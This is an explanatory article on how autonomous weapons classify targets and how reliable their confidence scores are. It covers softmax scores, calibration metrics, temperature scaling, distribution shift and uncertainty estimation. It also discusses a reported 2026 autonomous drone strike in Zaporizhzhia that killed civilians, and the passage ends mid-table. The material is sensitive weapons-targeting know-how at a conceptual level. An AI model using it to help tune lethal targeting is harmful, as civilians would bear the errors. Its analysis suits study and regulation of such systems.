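# Confidence calibration and hold-fire defaults in autonomous target classification

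## How a weapon goes from sensor data to a decision to fire

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Before attacking, its software must decide whether an object detected by the sensors belongs to a class that the weapon may attack, a step engineers call target classification. Software trained on examples to do this usually gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 with its answer, and designers can make the attack depend on that score.

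Because the weapon can act on its classification without a person's approval, anyone who builds, buys or regulates such weapons faces three questions. The first is how reliable the confidence score is, especially in conditions unlike the training data. The second is how the weapon should respond to uncertainty, including whether it should hold fire. The third is how to engineer that restraint so that it works over a battlefield as well as in a laboratory.

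The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of armed conflict, both define autonomous weapons in nearly the words used above. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* adds that after a person activates such a weapon, its sensor readings trigger the force, based on a target profile. The profile is a stored description, such as a shape or a radar signature, that the weapon compares with what it senses. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated examples. Its definition excludes weapons that merely navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to decide on but don't apply force themselves.

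### From detection to attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers behind enemy lines. It sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a camera and a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, the crew sets the target class to rocket launchers on a lorry chassis. This munition's target profile is encoded in a neural network trained on several thousand pictures of launchers and other vehicles, so nobody can read it as a list of measurements. The munition may search a square ten kilometres on a side for up to forty minutes. The crew sets the engagement threshold at 0.80, which is the level of confidence a classification must reach before the system treats an object as a target.

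Twenty minutes into the search, a long vehicle comes out of a wood onto a farm track. The first step is detection, in which the software scans each camera frame for patches that stand out as objects and draws a box around the vehicle. The box indicates only that an object is there.

A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame into a single moving object. This gives the classifier dozens of views of the vehicle instead of one, and gives the munition something to steer at. But if the vehicle passes under trees and a different one comes out, the tracker may start following that one instead.

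Next, the network classifies the object by giving each possible class a score, such as 0.87 for launcher, 0.11 for lorry and 0.02 for anything else. Launchers and lorries can be hard to tell apart because a bank of launch tubes under a tarpaulin looks much like a load of pipes. If the network is well calibrated, classifications scored at 0.87 are right about 87 times in 100, but the score alone does not guarantee that accuracy.

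The system then compares the confidence score with the firing threshold. Because 0.87 exceeds 0.80, it treats the vehicle as a target and the munition dives, though it may still miss. If the threshold had been 0.95, the munition would have kept circling with the same score.

Real systems follow much the same chain. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has defended US Navy ships against missiles since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and assesses whether it destroyed the target, all without operator input during the cycle, as Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

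The crew chose a category of target, and the machine identified the long vehicle as a member of it. Sari, an international lawyer, observes that "selection" could therefore mean both acts or only the machine's. He argues that neither identification nor selection is fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that definitions should depend on how the operator and the system divide the work. The ICRC instead emphasises that the user cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. Both descriptions fit the invented munition, because its crew has decided a good deal about launchers in general but nothing about this vehicle. This matters in law because attackers have a duty to verify their targets, and only the munition's tracker, classifier and threshold check this one.

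In a headquarters, the same network would be part of a decision-support system. An analyst would see the long vehicle on a screen with 0.87 beside it, and could ask for a second image, look up what else had moved along that track that week, or drop the matter. A munition in flight has few such ways to check a classification. Sari expects autonomous weapons, for the foreseeable future, to perform only some target-selection tasks, such as matching a candidate against a profile, because their onboard capabilities fall far short of a headquarters' processing capacity.

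### The two kinds of error

A false engagement is an attack on something that is not a lawful or intended target, as when the long vehicle is a lorry and the munition attacks it. A missed engagement is a failure to attack a target that the weapon should have attacked, as when the vehicle is a launcher and the munition flies on. Raising the threshold for attack reduces false engagements but increases missed ones. As an invented example, suppose that over many flights the munition meets 1,000 long vehicles, of which 100 are launchers and 900 are civilian lorries.

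| Engagement threshold | Launchers attacked | Missed engagements | False engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 92 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 82 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 40 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 spares eight lorries but lets another thirty-two launchers go. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a launcher does if it survives and on who is driving the lorries, and the classifier has no information about either. A commander whose own troops are under rocket fire might well choose a different threshold from one searching a busy supply road. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, but a better sensor or a better network can.

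The table also holds only for one mix of traffic. Suppose the same munition, with the same software and the same threshold of 0.80, were used in a district with 10 launchers among 990 lorries. If it told the two apart exactly as well as before, it would attack about eight launchers and five or six lorries. Roughly two in five attacks would be on lorries, compared with about one in seventeen in the first district, because launchers are rarer.

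Errors can also occur at other steps. The detector may miss a launcher under camouflage netting, so that it never reaches the classifier. A weapon can also correctly classify a launcher but kill civilians when it dives at it and hits the house next door.

### Where such weapons are in use

Most autonomous weapons now in service face an easier task than the invented munition. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them only against things that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many stay in a fixed place. Human operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. They include ship-defence guns such as Phalanx, active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and some loitering munitions, such as Israel's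 Harpy.

These habits make the weapon much less dependent on a confidence score to tell targets from harmless objects. Few harmless objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile, so a profile built on speed and direction rarely matches one. A launcher is harder to distinguish because it shares its chassis, its roads and often its tarpaulin with civilian lorries. The ICRC considers objects that become military only through their purpose or use harder still, because recognising them depends on context, which a generalised profile is ill suited to capture. For example, a lorry full of ammunition looks the same from the outside as one carrying civilian goods.

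The ICRC sees a recent trend towards loosening the limits on where armed forces may use such weapons and against what targets. Sari likewise expects advances in AI and sensors to extend autonomous targeting to more types of targets in more environments. The war in Ukraine is the most closely reported example so far.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia produces in large numbers. In August, a *New York Times* investigation concluded from the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators that the drone's onboard software had chosen the final target.

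Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and that on the approach the drone selected its own aim point, for instance a propane tank, from the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise. This would be a step beyond earlier practice. Meduza reports that both sides had previously used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it, which does not make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

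Some parts of the finding are better supported than others. Reporters from the newspaper saw the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode and photographed a small Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin, inside each. Nvidia confirmed what the modules were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, so their presence in those two drones has support from outside the Ukrainian government. However, neither drone was the one that killed the three people, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article.

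The evidence about the fatal drone itself comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. They reported that it flew in a group of about six drones, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also said the fatal drone's computer was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain images it used for navigation and examine code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. These claims are specific enough for another laboratory to check, but they come from one party to the war.

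The claim that the drone chose its own target is an inference from these findings. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, points out that a missing antenna would not prove it, because a drone without one could be following a programmed route. The code is better evidence, but showing what the software could recognise does not establish that it picked out a propane tank in the last seconds of this flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Tom's Hardware reports her judgement without conditions, but in Rzeczpospolita's version it holds only if the findings about the attack are confirmed.

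The drone missed its target. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), however, relayed the regional administration's first statement, which said the drone had struck the grounds of the station, killing two people and injuring nine. If the later, more detailed account is right, the three deaths are not evidence of a misclassification, because the software had, as far as anyone has reported, found the kind of object it was meant to find before the drone hit the building. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware reports what score the software gave the target it chose, or whether the code contained an engagement threshold.

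People had also decided beforehand what the software would look for. Local services told reporters that the Russian tests around the city targeted petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military objects, according to Rzeczpospolita. If propane tanks were on the target list, even a perfectly accurate classifier would have selected them. The city's air-defence commander told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike", while Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to follow particular objects. In the division of labour that Sari analyses, the commander was describing the machine's part and Kushnikov the part people had done in advance.

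The strike is one of several reported uses of autonomous drones in the war. Tom's Hardware dates the combat use of another Russian model, the V2U, to February 2025, and Meduza reports Ukrainian statements that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had tried out a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on defence technology, described autonomous target selection as being in the first stages of combat testing on both sides. UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating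 targets* reports his later count of dozens of Molniya drones a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector that can navigate by landmarks and work without constant contact with an operator. This is one official's count, and it covers a broader group than drones that choose their own targets.

The city's defenders have begun trying to fool the classifier as well as block the aircraft. They have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, so that the tanks no longer look like the ones the software was trained to recognise.

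## What a confidence score means and how calibration is measured

How much a crew can rely on the munition's score of 0.87 for the long vehicle depends first on how the neural network produces that number.

### From raw outputs to a score

For each picture, the last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, which engineers call a logit. A logit can be any size, positive or negative. The software raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total so that they sum to 1. This is the softmax function:

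score of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the long vehicle's logits are 3.77 for launcher, 1.70 for lorry and 0 for anything else. Their exponentials are 43.4, 5.5 and 1, which add to 49.9. Dividing each by that total gives scores of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The largest, 0.87, is the confidence score.

Softmax turns any three numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, even if they come from an untrained network. Doubling all three logits would keep the classes in the same order but raise the launcher's score to 0.98.

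Training pushes the scores towards real probabilities. Most classifiers learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the score for the true class shrinks. With unlimited data, this penalty is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. But with only a few thousand pictures, a large network can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly, then reduce the penalty further just by enlarging its logits. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers this as an explanation of overconfidence, which means scores that are higher than the classifier's actual accuracy.

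### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence score = p) = p

Calibration is defined for groups of answers because a single vehicle either is a launcher or isn't, so no test can show that a confidence score of 0.87 for it was correct. Hardly any answers share exactly the same score, so testers sort them into bins, such as all those scored between 0.8 and 0.9. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right.

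A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The usual diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few pictures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

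ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose testers run the munition's software on 1,000 detections that fall into two bins.

| Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all answers | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

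The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, the testers couldn't tell from the 0.08 alone that this classifier is overconfident.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 long vehicles are lorries. A program that ignores the picture and answers "lorry, 0.90" every time is right 900 times, so its ECE is zero, but it never finds a launcher. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven drawbacks of ECE, the first being that anyone can get a perfect value by giving every object the base rate of its class.

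An accurate classifier can still be badly calibrated. If it is right 97 times in 100 but scores every answer at 0.999, a crew that takes the score literally will expect one error in 1,000 answers but will see 30.

How well a threshold works also depends on whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A classifier that gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.97 to all its wrong ones is miscalibrated, since answers at 0.97 are never right, yet a threshold of 0.98 would stop every error. Researchers measure this ranking ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking limits how well any threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration lets the crew know what error rate to expect from the threshold they have picked.

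This gap between calibration and ranking occurs in real models. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Its confidence can be read from the number it writes when asked how sure it is, or from the probability it assigned internally to the words of its answer. In the smallest version, the written confidence had an ECE of 0.011, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of 0.56, which is nearly useless. The internal confidence had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. The written number was nearly always around 0.9 and the model was right about nine times in ten, so the written confidence matched the model's accuracy but gave almost no information about which answers were wrong. The test used only 100 food photographs, in clean and degraded versions, so the exact values may not carry over to other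 pictures, but the arithmetic behind the mismatch would be the same for vehicles.

### What a good average can hide

ECE counts every answer equally, but the munition attacks only when the answer is "launcher" and the score is above the threshold. Most of the objects the classifier identifies over a supply road are lorries, so good calibration on lorries can hide poor calibration on launchers.

Suppose 1,000 answers all have scores close to 0.95. Of these, 950 are "lorry", and 96% of them are right. The other 50 are "launcher", and only 76% of them are right. That makes 912 + 38 = 950 right answers, an accuracy of 0.95, so the point is on the diagonal and the ECE is zero. But 12 of the 50 "launcher" answers are wrong, while a crew going by the score would expect only two or three to be wrong.

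The ECE can also be low when the highest scores are badly overconfident. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers score above 0.95, with a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.77, and the rest are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is only 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, but 23% of the answers that pass a threshold of 0.95 are wrong.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and so can sort pictures into any classes a user names. The study found that after engineers tuned CLIP on some classes, its answers were underconfident on those classes and overconfident on new ones.

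Testers can also measure errors that the average hides. Class-wise calibration error works out the gap separately for each class, so that errors on lorries can't offset errors on launchers. Maximum calibration error takes the largest gap in any bin, which would be 0.20 in the example of the highest scores. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, and Lane agrees that it may suit safety-critical applications best, though he warns that in a small test set it depends heavily on where the bins fall. For a weapon with a fixed threshold, testers can more directly count how many of the "launcher" answers that would have triggered an attack were right.

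### The 2017 finding and temperature scaling

Concern about overconfident networks goes back largely to Guo and colleagues, who compared then-current networks with an older, much smaller one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, against 4.85% for the five-layer LeNet. A 152-layer network had an ECE of 5.48% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the combinations of network and dataset they tried fell between 4% and 10%. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, even as accuracy improved. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have found the cause.

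Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the scores after training with a single number. Engineers run the trained network, without changing it, on labelled pictures it hasn't seen and record the logits. They divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, apply softmax, and look for the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on those pictures. From then on, the software divides every logit by that T before it computes a score. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For the long vehicle, the result would be as follows.

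| Temperature | Launcher | Lorry | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The top label is "launcher" in every row, because dividing the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. But at a temperature of 1.5 the score drops below the engagement threshold of 0.80, so the munition keeps circling.

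Fitting this one number reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.48% to 1.86% on ImageNet. More elaborate corrections often did worse. One that fitted a matrix of numbers raised the CIFAR-100 ECE to 25.49%, because it had too many numbers to fit to a small set of images.

Temperature scaling doesn't give the classifier any new information about the vehicle. With only two classes, a threshold of 0.80 after scaling at 1.5 lets through exactly the same vehicles as a threshold of 0.89 before it, so a crew could get the same attacks by moving the threshold. Scaling makes the threshold easier to interpret, because a score of 0.80 should then be correct about 80% of the time. But the method applies one correction to every picture, although, as *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out, miscalibration varies widely between pictures.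 A single temperature can't correct both "launcher" scores that are too high and "lorry" scores that are slightly too low. The method also relies on the pictures used for fitting being like those the weapon will encounter, and on a battlefield they may not be.

### What newer models show

Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that newer, more accurate classifiers were no longer worse calibrated as a rule. Some of the most recent designs were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which do without the convolutions of earlier networks. Larger models within a family still tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar pictures. The amount of training data made little difference. One network had an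 ECE of about 0.018 whether its first round of training used 1.3 million pictures or 300 million. The team concluded that a network's architecture matters a great deal to its calibration, though they could only speculate about why.

Many current image models err towards underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of them with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, a simple correction, reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated than the older model. In a weapon, underconfidence would tend to cause missed engagements rather than false ones.

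A munition built on such a model may not be cautious. When the same researchers retrained several of the networks on four sets of medical images, the convolutional networks were now the better calibrated, whatever their generation, and temperature scaling helped less on three of the four sets than it had on ImageNet. Medical sets tend to be small, with few classes and far more examples of some than of others. A set of pictures of launchers and lorries would probably resemble them more than it resembles ImageNet, so the medical results seem the better guide.

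A vision-language model's calibration depends heavily on what engineers do to it after its original training. CLIP in its original form is generally well calibrated, and *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) treats it as the standard to match. Methods that adjust CLIP to each picture as it arrives make it more accurate but much more overconfident. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) measured this on four harder variants of ImageNet. Unadjusted CLIP was right on 57% of the pictures, with an average ECE of 5.0%. One adjustment raised accuracy to 60% and ECE to 12.1%, and another raised them to 63% and 28.5%. Temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE of both adjusted versions but didn't bring either down to that of unadjusted CLIP.

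Shrinking a model to fit a small computer can do similar damage. Ferdous stored the weights of the smaller Qwen2-VL at four-bit precision, a common way to save memory. Accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the AUROC of the internal confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.80. An acceptance test that measured only accuracy would have missed this second drop. A loitering munition has to carry its computer, so its makers have good reason to compress the network. They would then need to measure calibration and ranking again on the compressed version.

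The confidence these models state in words is the least dependable kind. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that four large multimodal models often stated 95% or more even when they were wrong. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, the ECE stayed above 20% however the researchers phrased the request. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can write out its reasoning, correct itself repeatedly, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. The stated confidence depended little on the content of the reasoning, and training intended to improve calibration could weaken the link further. Neither ECE nor AUROC detects this problem. If a weapon's software took its confidence score from a sentence the model had written, a low ECE would be poor grounds for trusting that score.

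### Objections to expected calibration error

All of these comparisons share the weaknesses of ECE, and the most awkward is that its value depends on how the tester draws the bins. If a bin is wide, overconfident and underconfident groups inside it can cancel out, making the ECE too low. Narrow bins each contain few answers, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error and make the ECE too high. Minderer and colleagues found that in one family of networks, more accurate models appeared either better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones, depending only on the number of bins.

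Small samples are a particular problem at high confidence scores, where attacks happen. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 50 "launcher" answers a score of 0.95 in a test. About one time in ten, it will get five or more of them wrong, for a measured accuracy of 90% or less. A classifier that is right only 90% of the time can likewise appear to be right 95% of the time by chance. Lane notes that, for the same underlying calibration, ECE falls as the test set grows, so figures from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

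Bins that each hold the same number of answers reduce the bias, and *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a fitted curve that estimates how accuracy varies with the score. But *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that, for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, no method can guarantee a good estimate from a finite test set without assumptions about the classifier.

The Brier score, which meteorologists devised to assess weather forecasts, avoids bins. For each answer it takes the difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then squares it and averages the squares:

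Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The version here uses a single confidence score per answer, and a fuller version averages over all the classes. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. It also rewards a classifier for telling easy cases from hard ones. When many answers share the same confidence score, the Brier score splits into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating the cases, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall.

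If each answer in the worked example's 1,000 detections has exactly the mean score of its bin, the penalty is 0.0070, the credit 0.0096 and the last term 0.1771, which gives a Brier score of 0.1745. Replacing every score with 0.77, the overall accuracy, improves the ECE from 0.08 to zero but slightly worsens the Brier score to 0.1771, because the classifier no longer separates its better answers from its weaker ones. However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a poor value doesn't show whether calibration or accuracy is the problem. Minderer and colleagues used it as a check on ECE and found that the model families compared similarly on both.

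All of these measures assume that the tester has a list of separate objects with known labels. A munition's software also has to find the objects, and *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared images, notes that a detector's confidence depends partly on how well it has placed the box and on how much empty background it has to search. The tracker also follows each object across many frames. Forty frames of the same lorry are nearly identical, so a test that counts them as forty separate results will greatly overstate the certainty of its calibration estimate.

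## Why confidence misleads in unfamiliar conditions

A calibration test measures how a classifier performs on the test pictures. If the munition's makers took those pictures in summer on one stretch of front, classifications scored 0.87 may well be right 87 times in 100 there, but nothing guarantees the same rate elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a classifier and the data it processes in use.

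### Three kinds of shift

Familiar launchers and lorries may look different when snow covers them or when the crew fits a new camera that renders colours and edges differently. Researchers call this covariate shift. The network's classes still include the correct one, but the images no longer resemble those it was trained on.

The mix of vehicles may also change while each vehicle looks the same as before (a shift in prevalence), as when the munition moves from a launcher unit's hiding area to a busy supply road.

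Semantic shift occurs when a type of vehicle appears that was not in the training images, such as a drilling rig with its mast folded flat along its back. The munition's network has a class for "anything else", but it learned that class from whatever other vehicles its trainers happened to include, so it may well classify the rig as a "launcher".

These changes often occur together. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used chest X-rays from two collections that differed in scanners, patients and the share of patients who were ill. A munition moved to another front in January could encounter snow, fewer launchers and an unfamiliar lorry on the same flight.

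### When launchers become rare

As the example of the two districts showed, false engagements make up a larger share of attacks where launchers are rarer, even if the classifier tells the two kinds of vehicle apart as well as before. The size of the effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose the classifier raises an alarm, meaning a "launcher" answer above the engagement threshold, for 95% of the launchers it sees and wrongly for 1% of the lorries. If π is the share of launchers among all the vehicles, the share of alarms that are right is

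P(launcher | alarm) = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.01(1 − π))

For 10,000 vehicles, this gives the following results.

| Share of launchers | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |

A crew that tested the munition on equal numbers of lorries and valid targets would expect one false engagement in a hundred attacks, but on the supply road about half the attacks would hit lorries.

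This shift shows up in the alarm rate, which falls from 48% of vehicles to about 2%. It isn't visible in any single image, because launchers and lorries look just as they did in training, and a munition that encounters a dozen vehicles in forty minutes can't estimate the alarm rate.

Engineers can correct the scores if the crew knows the new proportions of launchers and lorries. Suppose a two-class network is well calibrated on equal numbers of each and gives a vehicle a 0.95 probability of being a launcher, or odds of 19 to 1. If only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the odds before looking are 1 to 99 rather than even, so the engineers divide 19 by 99. This gives odds of about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of 0.16. To be 80% sure, the crew would need an original score above 0.997. The correction assumes that each class still looks as it did in training and that somebody knows what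 share of the vehicles are launchers, though the crew has often sent the munition to find that out.

### Uncertainty about the picture and about the unknown

Unknown types and changes in appearance are harder to correct for, because they affect how the network interprets the image itself. Researchers usually start by separating aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the observation itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the classifier has not learned. More or better training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

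A badly blurred launcher is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Through haze at long range, launchers and lorries produce the same smudge of pixels, and further training would at best teach the network how often such smudges turn out to be launchers. The uncertainty is irreducible only in the sense that more training can't remove it, since the munition could reduce it by flying closer. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

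The uncertainty about a sharp picture of the drilling rig is epistemic, because the network hasn't been trained to recognise rigs. Training it on a few dozen labelled pictures of rigs would probably resolve the uncertainty, but taking a closer picture of this one wouldn't help.

Decoys can cause either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, depending on the training data. Suppose the enemy has built dummy launchers that this camera can't tell from real ones. If the training set contained no dummies, the network may classify one as a real launcher with 0.97 confidence. This mistake is epistemic, because the network has not learned that some objects with this appearance are harmless. If developers then add labelled dummies to the training set, the network still can't tell them from real launchers, but it can learn that, say, four in ten such objects are fakes, and its score drops to about 0.60.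 Training has turned epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which a different sensor might remove by telling the two apart. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes more generally that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the chosen model, since a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise.

### The dispute over separating the two

If software could measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately, the munition could take another look at a blurred vehicle and leave an unknown one alone. Researchers disagree about whether software can separate them, and part of the disagreement is about definitions.

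Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions of uncertainty. In one of their examples, training has left only two hypotheses about an object. For the long vehicle, these would be that it is certainly a launcher and that it is certainly a lorry. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses would call it maximal here. Those who define it by the number of remaining hypotheses would call it close to zero, since training has ruled out all but two. Others would judge it by how many training pictures resembled the vehicle.

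In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of estimators on ImageNet and found none that gave separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report that the two estimates in that benchmark had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put the images in nearly the same order. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at picking out unfamiliar images.

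Correlation alone doesn't prove that the estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty, because pictures taken in fog may be both blurred and rare in the training set. A better test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks whether the estimate of the other stays the same. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports results from a benchmark built on this idea. Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, did best, but no method passed fully.

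*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The study gave each kind of uncertainty its own part of the network and its own training target. The epistemic part was trained on prediction errors, and the aleatoric part on ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement between human annotators. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two uncertainty estimates on five benchmarks without hurting performance. However, the epistemic part learns from errors on pictures that the trainers have, so these results leave open whether it would respond to a vehicle unlike any in those pictures, which is the most important question for a weapon.

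Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty is at fault. Many researchers define it as the part of uncertainty that shrinks with more training data, and measure it by how much the answer depends on facts the network hasn't learned. Young proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. In the drilling rig example, if none of the training pictures contains a rig, ten million more from the same roads may reveal nothing about rigs, while one labelled picture of a rig could settle the question. The uncertainty is then epistemic by the measure but not by the definition.

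Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. In his construction, a classifier with the second kind passes every calibration test, and recalibrating it does not help. This distinction matters more to a weapon's makers than the argument over terminology, because an army can collect footage of one supply road for years without learning anything about the vehicles on another.

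Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, have released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known true uncertainty, so that researchers can check estimates against it. They too note that no definition is universally accepted. The distinction between kinds of uncertainty still helps explain why a classifier failed, but the evidence so far gives little reason to let a munition act on its own estimate of which kind it faces.

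### How software estimates unfamiliarity

To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same pictures from different random starting points, then average their scores. The spread between the networks serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The standard calculation uses entropy, written H, which is 0 bits when a network is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two classes:

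H(average scores) = average of H(each network's scores) + disagreement

The sum on the left is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Three invented pictures, each classified by four networks into one of two classes, would give these values.

| Picture | "Launcher" scores | Total | Average of each | Disagreement |
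|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred launcher | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
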